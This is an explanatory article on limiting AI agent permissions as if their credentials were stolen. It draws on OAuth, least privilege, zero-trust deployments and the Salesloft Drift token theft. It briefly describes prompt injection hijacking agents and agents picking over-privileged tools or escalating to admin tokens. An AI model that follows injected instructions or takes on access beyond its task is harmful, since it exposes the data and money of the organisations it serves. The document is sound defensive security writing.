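# Designing AI agent permissions as if the agent's credentials were already stolen

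## What it means to assume an agent's credentials are stolen

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software tools that let it act on other computer systems as well as write text. It might read a mailbox, edit a database or pay refunds to customers. To do any of this, it needs credentials, which are secrets or signed tokens that a system accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) similarly describes an agent as a model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. Anyone who controls the agent or holds a copy of its credentials can do whatever the credentials permit.

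Assuming that an agent's credentials are stolen means setting its permissions as if efforts to make the agent more trustworthy and to guard its credentials better had both failed. The designer considers what a hostile stranger could do with a credential before it stopped working, and keeps removing permissions until the organisation could tolerate the worst outcome.

### How an agent acts on another system

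The model reaches outside systems only through a surrounding program, which engineers often call the harness. The model generates short structured text that names a tool and fills in the arguments, such as the refund tool, an order number and $40. The harness reads that text, attaches a credential and sends the request over the network. The payment system checks the credential, then pays the refund or rejects the request. The harness feeds the result back to the model, which generates the next call. Microsoft stresses in its July 2026 security guidance that agents run through such sequences without a human approving each step.

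The payment system receives a credential and a request but not the conversation behind them, so it cannot tell a careful decision from a foolish one, or the agent from somebody using a copy of the agent's credential. A line in the prompt forbidding refunds above $100 does not change what the payment system will accept. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this in terms of blast radius, meaning everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before somebody has to make a new authorisation decision. The radius depends on what the agent can do through its credentials, its network routes and any service that will act for it, so a written warning does not reduce it.

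An agent's credential can let it act on behalf of a user, with that user's authority, or under its own identity. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to decide which applies. They discover this omission during an incident, when the logs may record which tool ran but not who authorised it.

### Keys, tokens and how they end

The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to a program and that usually works until somebody cancels it. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person and has its own permissions. Both tend to create standing access, which is permission that stays in place whether or not a task needs it.

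Tokens allow finer control. The usual standard for them is OAuth 2.0, which Hardt set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012) to replace password sharing. Without it, a user who wanted an outside application to fetch her data had to give it her password. The application could then reach far more of her account than it needed, with no time limit. She could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application, and a break-in at any one of them exposed the password. Under OAuth, she approves a request and a server issues the application an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. Scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. In Hardt's example, a printing service gets access to a user's protected photos without learning her password.

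Access tokens are often short-lived, so the server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user to approve again. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) advises servers to issue bearer tokens that last an hour or less, because a leaked one then does less harm.

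A five-minute access token does not limit a thief to five minutes if the thief also has a refresh token that never expires. Watson (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* that OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens expire. Watson's working draft would have servers send applications two limits: how long a refresh token can go unused before it expires, and when the user's permission ends. If an unused refresh token expires after seven days and the permission ends after ten, an application that renews on day seven gets a token that lasts only three more days.

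Thieves have good reason to prefer refresh tokens because, as Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues explain in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025), a refresh token represents everything the user granted to the application, while an access token can be narrower. One of their countermeasures is to replace the refresh token at every use. If a thief and the rightful application both try to use the same token, the second to do so presents a token that the server has already replaced. The server cannot determine which one is the thief, so it cancels the current token and makes the application ask for permission again.

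Revoking a credential means cancelling it before it expires, and this does not always take effect immediately. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, warn of a delay during which some servers have been notified of the cancellation and others have not. They also describe a larger gap with access tokens that carry their permissions inside them, which a system can accept without checking back with the issuer. Revoking the refresh token stops renewals, but such an access token may keep working until it expires.

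### Copied, hijacked or simply mistaken

Somebody can copy a credential and misuse it. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), coding agents keep credentials in environment variables and configuration files. Every tool process and sub-agent inherits them, and any other process running under the same user account can read them. A copied bearer token works just like the original, so the thief can use it from another machine while the agent keeps running normally.

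An attacker can also use an agent's credentials without stealing them, by hijacking the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. An attacker who has taken over a user's account can give the agent instructions directly. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the second case for an enterprise agent whose credentials give access to proprietary source code. The attacker exploits no flaw in any system, because the agent already has the authority to carry out the requests.

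An agent can also misjudge its task without any attacker involved. It might delete the wrong table, or refund a whole list of orders when the user meant only one. Agents also choose tools with more privileges than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

Theft, hijacking and misjudgment look the same to the payment system, because each produces a request with a valid credential and the system decides by what that credential permits. If the credential covers only orders from the past month, a refund on an older order fails regardless of who or what requested it. One set of limits, enforced outside the agent, therefore bounds all these failures, and the designer need not predict which will happen. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture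 for AI Agents* (2026) also concludes that the protection should hold as agents grow more capable, since no agent can reason its way into misusing a credential that nobody issued. That seems right for the missing credential, but less clearly so for the surrounding system, where a more capable agent may be better at finding another credential.

Origin restrictions, which make a credential work only from named networks or machines, stop a thief who copies a key and tries it from elsewhere. They do nothing about a hijacked agent, whose requests come from the approved machine, or about an agent that has misread its instructions. Sender-constrained tokens, which work only together with a private key held by the rightful user, have the same weakness. The security guidance of Lodderstedt and colleagues recommends them as a defense against token theft but warns that they fail when an attacker also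 obtains the key, as happens with corrupted client software. Storing the key in a separate security module helps a little, because the attacker can then use the token only while the client is online.

A careless origin check can fail even against copied credentials. Some services sit behind a proxy server and read the sender's address from a header that the proxy forwards. If the proxy also forwards headers that outsiders wrote, an outsider can put an approved address in that header and pass the check.

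When an access token expires, a thief who holds only that token loses access. But a hijacked agent keeps running, and its harness may keep fetching new tokens. Expiry therefore limits the damage from a hijacked agent only if renewal also stops, for example when the task ends.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The rule behind these limits dates from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this least privilege and proposed it mainly to limit the damage from accident or error. They address theft elsewhere in the paper, where they mention passwords with an expiry date or a fixed number of uses, which limit how long a compromised password is useful. Two more of their eight principles matter for agents. A system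 should refuse access unless somebody has granted it, and it should check every access to every object.

Organisations settled for giving employees permissions by job role because nobody could issue new ones for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that agents make this compromise unnecessary because their tasks arrive as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also makes least privilege its Principle 1 and asks developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of a lasting agent identity. Microsoft observes that most real deployments keep the agent's identity stable to manage it throughout its life, and grant extra permissions only for the duration of a specific workflow.

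*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks the principle into levels:

- which tools the agent has at all
- whether the current step needs the tool it has selected
- the arguments of the call, such as recipient, file path or amount
- how much data comes back to the model
- how much authority passes to a sub-agent

For a refund agent, the arguments probably matter most, because permission to "issue refunds" doesn't specify how much or to whom. According to the same survey, software that derives permissions from a request may grant more than the user intended if somebody has manipulated the request. Permissions that are too narrow can also cause problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an account of a year of internal deployments in which such permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information.

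Smaller permissions reduce another kind of failure but do not eliminate it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records with debugging output.

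Hardy argued that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit their holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output file, and the compiler would use a separate one for statistics.

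An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its employer's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. If Tymshare had limited the compiler's permission to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But a user could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it as the place for debugging output, which is why Hardy reminds readers that this file needs protection too. This would be within-scope harm, done entirely through a permission the compiler needed for its work, so cutting scope further could not prevent it without also stopping that work.

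### Assume breach and zero trust

Assume breach is the same way of thinking applied to a whole network: engineers design it on the premise that an attacker is already inside. Zero trust is the security architecture that follows from this. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with the number SP 800-207, explain the problem with an airport. Passengers pass one checkpoint, and after that everyone in the boarding area counts as trusted. Zero trust shrinks the boarding area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. The publication gives seven tenets, which come to roughly this:

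1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication needs securing, and a place on the internal network earns no trust.
3. Access lasts for a session, carries the least privilege the task needs, and does not extend automatically to other resources.
4. A dynamic policy decides on access, using facts such as identity, the state of the device and past behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
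6. Systems check identity and permission before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating during use.
7. The organisation gathers information about its devices, network and access requests and uses it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues call these principles an ideal that a given organisation may not fully reach, and they claim only limited protection against stolen credentials. Someone with the credentials and computer of a human resources employee may still be able to open the employee database. A properly built system should prevent them from using that account to reach resources outside its normal use. Writing well before current software agents existed, Rose and colleagues also warn that an attacker could trick an agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf, or take its credentials and impersonate it. An agent may also be able to log in with weaker proof of identity than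 a person, using an API key where a human administrator would need a second proof of identity.

### A worst-case bound

How small should the permissions be? It helps to put a number on the damage. The following bound is this reference's own illustration and comes from no standard:

**worst-case loss = sum over permitted actions of: min(cap, rate × time usable) × harm per action × share that cannot be undone**

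The cap is the largest number of times the receiving system will carry out an action, and the rate is how fast it will do so. The time usable ends when the credential expires without renewal or revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. A cautious designer gives little weight to revocation because it depends on somebody noticing the misuse.

Take an agent that can issue refunds of $100 each, at up to 60 a minute.

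| Limits on the credential | Refunds possible | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Works for one hour | 3,600 | $360,000 |
| Works for five minutes | 300 | $30,000 |
| Five minutes, at most 50 refunds | 50 | $5,000 |
| The same, with a hold that recovers 90% of the money | 50 | $500 |

Once the cap is in place, the credential's five-minute life does not reduce the loss any further here, because an attacker reaches the limit of 50 refunds in 50 seconds. Without a cap, the short life limits the loss, but only if renewal stops. A credential that renews itself for a day allows 86,400 refunds, or $8.64 million.

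The loss also depends on whether the cap applies to each token or to the agent's whole account. If the payment system allows 50 refunds per token and a hijacked agent obtains a new token every five minutes, the loss over an hour is $60,000 before any recovery. A cap across all the account's tokens keeps it at $5,000. The payment system also has to enforce the $100 limit per refund, and recovering 90% depends on somebody spotting the bad refunds before the hold ends.

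The bound leaves out further credentials that an attacker finds along the way. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this difficulty by asking whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X. The answer requires checking O'Hara's access to the file, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. An agent's permissions can lead to further permissions in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions an agent taking on a backup administrator's role, editing an identity policy or retrieving a stored administrative token. Adding up the permitted actions one by one also misses what they do in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve somebody else's access to it. If a permission can create, retrieve or widen other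 permissions, the total must include everything those other permissions allow.

The formula also leaves out disclosed data. An operator can hold a refund for a day but cannot take back a customer file that a stranger has already read, so the share of disclosure harm that cannot be undone is close to 1. The harm per action is also hard to estimate. A thousand support messages may contain nothing of value, or one of them may contain a password, which raises the problem of further credentials again. For an agent that mostly reads, the formula gives at best a count of exposed records, and the designer still has to judge what they are worth to whoever takes them.

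## What zero-trust deployments have shown

Organisations began designing for stolen credentials well before AI agents held any, so most practical experience concerns employees and ordinary software. Two deployments have detailed public records. Google rebuilt access to its internal systems in a project called BeyondCorp, and its engineers wrote papers about the design and the trouble they had introducing it. The US government ordered its agencies to adopt zero trust, and auditors and military testers have since published their findings.

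### One request through BeyondCorp

Google created BeyondCorp in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 series of intrusions into Google and other companies. Work began in 2010, according to *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017). Until then, a computer in a Google office could reach internal services because it was on the company network, and an employee at home joined that network through a virtual private network (VPN). Google (2019) gives remote work as its first reason for rethinking this model, so security was not the only motive.

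*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an access system that does not trust a request more because it comes from the internal network. Access depends on who the user is and what state her device is in. When an employee opens an internal billing tool on her laptop, the system checks both, even if she is on the internal network.

1. Google has already recorded the laptop in a device inventory, which combines data from more than 15 sources. The record covers things like the operating system version, the last security scan and the assigned owner.
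2. Software called the Trust Inferer has read that record and given the laptop a trust tier. The highest tiers may require an encrypted disk, the latest security patches and consistent data from every source. A laptop that lacks a critical patch may reach only the services that repair it.
3. The tool's web address leads to the Access Proxy, a server that stands in front of Google's internal services. The laptop presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
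4. The proxy confirms the employee's identity with Google's login service.
5. The proxy asks a central Access Control Engine for a yes or no. The engine works through a list of rules and applies the first that matches. An early rule refuses everyone whose access Google has revoked. Other rules cover a single service, and each service has a minimum trust tier.
6. If the answer is yes, the proxy removes the employee's login credential from the request and forwards the rest to the billing tool, along with the laptop's trust level. It also logs the user, the device and the decision.

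In *BeyondCorp Part III*, Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016) explain that removing the credential prevents the billing tool from sending it back through the proxy. An attacker who takes over the billing tool therefore does not collect its users' logins. The paper also acknowledges that a central proxy may be unable to enforce detailed rules, such as whether a particular employee may change a particular record. Google leaves those rules to the service behind the proxy.

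The design protects well against copied credentials. A stranger who has only the employee's password lacks the laptop's key. If somebody installs the laptop's certificate on another machine, the inventory software detects the duplicate and lowers the trust tiers. Cittadini and colleagues also considered theft of the key that signs all of Google's device certificates. A thief could use it to make new certificates, but the gateways would reject them until the devices appeared in the inventory.

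Malware on the employee's own laptop is a harder case, because its requests come from the employee's machine under the employee's name. Google then depends on a scan or an antivirus report to lower the laptop's tier. The design also limits how much any one device can reach. As a device gains access to more sensitive data, Google shortens the life of its credentials and checks more often that a person is there.

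### A migration that took years

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer et al., 2017) reports that installing the network layer that identifies each device took years, and that it took several more before the trust tiers could control where a device connected. Google built a new network, from which devices could reach servers only through the gateways, and moved devices onto it as they became ready. It chose this over tightening the old network one service at a time.

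To find out which devices were ready, engineers put a simulator on employees' computers. The computers stayed on the old network while the simulator logged every connection that the new one would block. This revealed unplanned dependencies, including services that Google had supposedly shut down but were still running with no clear purpose. Many workstations relied on shared file servers whose protocols lacked strong encryption and authentication. Some design software depended so heavily on those servers that it needed a separate solution. Other programs could not present a certificate.

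Web applications were much easier. Once they were behind the proxy, an automated process moved more than half of Google's devices to the new network within a year. Google later made the new network the default, site by site, for everyone except people whose jobs still depended on incompatible software.

Google's inventory data also contained errors, because staff mistyped serial numbers and repair shops swapped parts between machines. Osborn and colleagues warn that a tiny fraction of mismatched records can lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they need. Exceptions made the system more complex, until it was no longer obvious why it had refused someone. Google gave every exception an owner and an expiry date, which its software enforced.

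By 2017, BeyondCorp accounted for 0.3% of the issues Google's technical support handled, down from 0.8% at first. Peck and colleagues say it caused 30% fewer support issues than comparable internal IT changes, and they roughly estimate that the productivity gains easily outweighed the cost. Other organisations will probably find deployment harder, because Google prefers browser-based applications wherever possible, which Peck and colleagues call somewhat unusual in the industry, and could write its own tools for the rest.

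These figures measure disruption and are weak evidence about security. Osborn and colleagues believe that BeyondCorp substantially improved Google's security, but they do not compare intrusions before and after. The closest thing to a measured security result comes from Google's response to an exploitable flaw in plugins bundled with Chrome. Google wrote a rule that sent outdated browsers to an update page and enforced it across the company within 30 minutes. According to Cittadini and colleagues, the number of vulnerable browsers then fell very quickly.

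### The federal deadline

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), also known as memorandum M-22-09, gave agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024, meaning 30 September 2024, to meet specific goals. The main ones were:

- Staff must log in with a method that resists phishing, such as a government smart card. Codes sent by text message and prompts on a phone no longer qualify.
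- When a system decides whether to let a user in, it must consider at least one fact about the device as well as the user's identity.
- Agencies must have a complete inventory of the devices they operate.
- They must encrypt web traffic and DNS requests (the lookups that turn site names into network addresses) inside their own networks.
- They must treat every application as if anyone on the internet could reach it, and test it accordingly.
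- They must categorise their data and log access across the whole agency.

OMB described all this as a starting point and aimed only for an early level of maturity, but agencies still struggled. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 22 civilian agencies for *Cybersecurity*, published on 18 November 2026. As of August 2026, almost two years after the deadline, five of them had addressed all the zero-trust guidance that GAO checked. Officials blamed limited staffing and money, among other things, for the shortfall.

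Bracken (2026) reports in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* that twenty agencies had fully developed plans and NASA had a partial one. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan because it was tracking progress separately in each of its many component agencies. OMB had also told agencies to document how mature zero trust was on their most valuable and highest-impact systems. Thirteen had done so fully, six partly and three not at all.

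Bracken's headline goes further than the audit, in which GAO judged whether agencies' plans and documents covered the guidance but did not test whether their controls work. An agency could write an excellent plan and still leave an old administrator key valid for years. The health department, meanwhile, may have better controls than its missing plan suggests. But nine agencies that cannot fully report the progress of their most important systems are unlikely to have finished securing them.

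Agencies' own expectations were a poor guide to whether they would meet the zero-trust requirements on time. In a survey that Security Magazine covered before the deadline, 63% of respondents said their agency would meet them on time or early. The survey and the GAO audit measured somewhat different things, so comparing their figures does not show exactly how far off these expectations were. Respondents also named rebuilding or replacing old infrastructure as a main challenge (58%), which fits Google's experience.

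### The Defense Department's programme

The Defense Department has its own strategy, also from 2022, with a later deadline. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the department wants zero trust everywhere by fiscal year 2027. It measures progress in "activities", with 91 at the target level and 152 at the advanced level. The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the 91 target-level activities into three phases of 14, 36 and 41. In the first phase, called discovery, each part of the department lists its data, applications, users and "non-person entities", a category that should include AI agents.

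KPMG (2025), a consultancy that advises on such projects, writes that the department reported completing only 14% of its target activities by the end of 2024. GAO found that four of the 24 departmental IT business programmes it reviewed had no plan for zero trust by the 2027 deadline.

These are all counts of adoption, and they are good evidence that zero trust is slow and difficult for large organisations with old systems. They provide little evidence of whether it works, because an activity can count as complete even if it would stop no attack, and nobody has weighted the activities by how much harm they prevent.

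### Comparing adopters with everyone else

One way to better estimate the effect of zero trust is to compare losses at organisations with and without it, using breach-cost surveys or insurers' claims records. But the effect is hard to isolate because well-run organisations adopt zero trust and also do other things that reduce losses, such as patching faster, keeping better backups and employing people who notice when something is wrong.

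The resulting error can be large. Take 100 adopters, 80 of them well run, and 100 other organisations, 20 of them well run. Suppose that each year 5% of well-run organisations suffer a breach and 20% of the rest do, and that zero trust has no effect whatsoever. The adopters will then have 8 breaches and the others 17. An analyst who compared only the totals would conclude that zero trust had cut breaches by more than half. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

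Surveys of breach costs are also limited if they include only breached organisations. They might show that zero trust makes breaches cheaper, but not whether it prevents any. Insurance claims can show how often breaches happen, but insurers may know about a customer's controls only from a questionnaire the customer filled in. A yes on that questionnaire may not distinguish a firm that has moved one application behind a proxy from Google.

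Adjusting for size and industry helps only a little, since good management is hard to measure. Even within one company, the effects of different changes are hard to separate. Osborn and colleagues report that building an accurate device inventory raised the share of Google's machines with the latest security patches. If intrusions fell afterwards, patching would explain part of the drop, and Google could have improved patching without changing how it grants access.

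A staged rollout would allow a better comparison, between offices that have moved to zero trust and offices that are still waiting. Google's rollout would have suited this poorly because it started near the project team and then favoured sites with local technical experts. Choosing the order of offices at random would make the comparison much more informative, though intrusions are rare enough that it might require many offices and several years.

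### When testers attack

Adversarial tests avoid some of this, since testers can attack the system directly. The Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, DOT&E, runs such tests during military exercises. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022. DOT&E's red teams, which play the attacker, routinely broke through network perimeters, and DOT&E takes this as support for assuming breach. It also observed "positive outcomes" where military organisations had adopted some combination of zero-trust measures.

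DOT&E's evidence is encouraging but rather weak. It gives no figures for how much the partial measures helped, and it had not yet seen a complete implementation. It found that least privilege remained a challenge across the department. It also says the benefit depends on well-trained defenders, whom it calls the most important factor in surviving an attack. In at least two commands, red teams that started with access to the headquarters network could not break in further or move around. DOT&E credits this to staff who had hardened those networks, but does not say how much of the hardening was zero trust.

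Most exercises were also milder than a real attack by a capable state. Commanders seldom allowed realistic disruption, and red teams often worked under restrictive rules, with limited tools and only a week or two. A defense that survives such an exercise may fail against an intruder who has months to look around.

The most complete published result comes from Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for email, documents and collaboration, which runs on Microsoft software. The U.S. Navy says it has more than 560,000 users, while GovCIO Media's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust with Flank Speed* reports more than 470,000. The department's zero-trust office sponsored two "purple team" assessments of Flank Speed, in which attackers and defenders work together. The first, in summer 2023, tested it against the 91 target activities. The second, in spring 2024, covered all 152 activities, with two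 months of preparation and a month of testing. Flank Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 additional activities.

This is better evidence than an audit of plans, because people attacked the system. But the published score only counts activities. The Navy does not say how many attacks the testers tried, how far they got, or how the same attacks would have fared against the platform Flank Speed replaced. The testers used both penetration testing and demonstrations of the service, and the Navy does not say which activities passed by which method. Microsoft, whose products were being tested, took part. Its engineers may have helped the others test more deeply, but the company had an interest in a good result.

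Flank Speed was also an unusually favourable place to try zero trust, because the Navy built it as a new cloud service without the old software that delayed Google and the civilian agencies. The published results support the conclusion that a large organisation can build a new service with nearly all the controls in place, and that those controls can pass a cooperative test. Randy Resnick, who leads the department's zero-trust effort, went further than these results when he concluded that such defenses "work very effectively" against the latest attacks.

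Sceptics also point out that zero trust leaves much unprotected. DOT&E supports adopting it but warns that it protects data on ordinary computer networks, while the military also faces attacks by radio or directly on the control systems of aircraft and ships. Relatively simple radio attacks caused major disruption in some of its tests. DOT&E also complained in 2022 that contracts with cloud companies kept the department from independently testing the infrastructure underneath its services. Defenders of zero trust can fairly reply that no single architecture covers everything, and that limiting access to data is worthwhile even if a ship's control system needs other protection. But for the same reason, a high score on zero-trust activities does not measure an organisation's overall risk.

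### Applying this to agents

Several of Google's methods would transfer to agents with little change. An organisation can list its agents and what each can reach, put a proxy in front of its services, keep long-lived credentials away from services that do not need them, and give every exception an owner and an expiry date. It can also copy the simulator by having the proxy log each call that narrower permissions would have blocked, so the agent's owner could see what ordinary tasks need before removing any permissions. The log would miss rare tasks, and the agent would keep its wide permissions during the trial.

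Federal agencies have hardly started applying zero trust to AI. Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice*, a page promoting a survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, reports near-universal agreement that zero trust should treat AI like any other identity. Yet only 11% had fully integrated AI into their zero-trust systems, and 24% had real visibility into how AI uses APIs. These figures are again self-reported.

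Responding quickly matters more with agents than with human users. Google could enforce a new rule across the whole company in 30 minutes, which was impressive for a rule about outdated browsers. In that time, the refund agent from the previous section could pay out $180,000 if it issued 60 $100 refunds a minute without a cap. Google can block a known user faster than it can write a new rule, but someone must first notice a reason to do so. Caps that apply before anyone notices therefore deserve more weight for agents than they had in BeyondCorp, where human speed limited how many requests a user could make in a minute.

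The checks on devices and people transfer less well:

| Check on an employee | What it shows | Nearest equivalent for an agent | What the equivalent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate on the laptop | The request comes from a known machine | A private key on the agent's server | A hijacked agent runs on the same server |
| Patches and security scans | The laptop is probably free of known malware | Checks on the harness and its configuration | Hidden instructions in an email the agent reads |
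| Touching a security key | A person is present | A human approves the action | The human may approve without reading |

A fully patched server can run an agent that is following a stranger's instructions. This problem could be partly addressed with trust tiers like BeyondCorp's. The harness could lower an agent's tier once the agent has read text from outside the organisation, much as Google lowers the tier of a laptop with a missing patch. But Google can usually tell whether a patch is missing, whereas reading outside text doesn't show that an agent has been compromised. Nearly every useful agent reads outside text, and most of that text is harmless, so this rule would leave many agents on the lowest tier for most of the day.

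Login factors help even less with agents. BeyondCorp's proxy can skip the user check when a program requests security updates without a user behind it. That is reasonable for a program that only downloads updates, but an agent may need to send money. OMB, writing about human users, warns agencies not to rely generally on tools that issue short-lived, single-factor credentials in place of multi-factor login. An agent's access token is usually this kind of credential, and adding a second factor requires a person to step in.

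Employees may connect from many places, but an agent often runs on servers with fixed addresses, so its owner can easily refuse requests from anywhere else, as Okta did before the Salesloft Drift theft. OMB holds that no network should count as trusted, and it expects agencies to stop requiring that access to applications run through particular networks. An address rule is compatible with that principle as long as it adds to the other checks and doesn't replace any of them.

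The hardest difference to handle is how much access one task can need. Osborn and colleagues explain trust tiers using a catering company, where the delivery crew needs a wedding's address but not access to the billing system. An agent told to move that wedding to another date might need the address, the couple's emails, the suppliers' calendars and the invoices within a few minutes. If the company gives the agent the tier required for invoices, the agent has that tier while it reads emails from strangers. The company could instead grant billing access only for the step that changes an invoice, but then another program has to recognise when that step has begun. If that program relies only on a request from the agent, a hijacked agent can gain access by making the same request.

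## The theft of an AI chat agent's tokens at Salesloft Drift

The theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift in August 2025 allows a more direct comparison than the zero-trust deployments do. One attacker tried tokens for the same application against many organisations with different settings, and several of those organisations published what happened.

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* describes it as an AI chat agent for sales and leads. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their clients, sales and support requests. They approved the connection through OAuth, and Drift kept the resulting tokens in its own cloud environment. Anyone who got into that environment could use the tokens to reach the data of hundreds of companies.

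### From a code repository to 700 organisations

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, dates the first break-in to March 2025. The attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, until June and used it to download the contents of several repositories and add a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, also found that the attacker had copied secrets from environment variables. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attacker access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

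The thief used these tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The thief exported large volumes of Salesforce records, then searched them for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", and the number may be small as a share of all its customers.

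On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and according to Google the attacks stopped. But Salesloft had incorrectly told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but revocation was slower for customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, because they had to cancel the key in each service themselves.

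### Why the requests looked normal

The tokens were genuine and the customers had approved Drift. No employee had to log in, so the thief never faced a password prompt or a second factor. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) covers this theft and similar ones, and reports that the activity often looked just like an integration's normal activity, which left little for tools that watch for suspicious sign-ins to detect.

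Drift's traffic should come only from a published list of network addresses, but the thief connected from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. One of the thief's programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Salesforce had the information it needed to refuse these requests, but it would do so only for customers that had set a rule about which addresses to allow. A rule that allowed all of AWS would still have let the thief in, because one of the thief's addresses belonged to AWS, where Drift also ran.

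The scope of the tokens determined how much the thief could take. At Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, the thief could use the Drift token to list the kinds of records in Salesforce, count accounts, contacts and users, and export the text of support cases in bulk. A website chatbot may need to look up a contact and save a conversation, but it has no obvious need to export a company's support correspondence. Microsoft notes that applications in these campaigns inherited users' privileges, so a connection approved from an account with broad privileges can have broad privileges too. Cloudflare now advises companies not to use administrator accounts for vendors.

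Drift Email's narrower grant limited what the thief could reach. Its tokens worked only for mailboxes that somebody had specifically connected, and Google says the thief could not have reached any other account in the same organisation. Elastic, a software company, reports that the theft exposed one of its mailboxes and may have let the thief read the emails in it. A small number of those emails contained potentially valid credentials, and Elastic warned the customers concerned.

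Long-lived refresh tokens made the theft worth planning months ahead. Older Salesforce documentation gives "valid until revoked" as the default for refresh tokens, so a connection that a company approved once and forgot could keep working for years. Removing unused connections is the simplest remedy. Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025) reports that Secureworks, a security company covered by the same notice, had shut down Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Sophos still used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, so there was no Salesforce token to steal.

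### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the intrusion, to the second. All times are in UTC.

- **12 August, 22:14.** The thief uses the stolen credential for the first time and lists the kinds of records in Cloudflare's Salesforce instance.
- **13 August.** The thief studies how support cases are structured and runs a broad query on them.
- **14 August.** The thief counts accounts, contacts and users, examines how support staff handle cases, and looks up the limits on API use.
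- **16 August.** After almost 48 hours of silence, the thief returns to count the cases.
- **17 August, 11:11:56.** From a new address, the thief starts a bulk export of the case text. It finishes at 11:15:18, and 24 seconds later the thief deletes the export job to hide it.
- **20 August.** Salesloft revokes the tokens.
- **23 August.** Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare what has happened.

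Cloudflare's data was exported three days before the tokens were revoked and six days before the company learned of the theft. The export took 202 seconds, so even a five-minute access token would have lasted long enough. A short-lived token that couldn't be renewed would have hindered the thief's four and a half days of exploration before the export. But the thief could probably have skipped most of that exploration, because the same tool worked on one organisation after another and support cases are a standard kind of Salesforce record.

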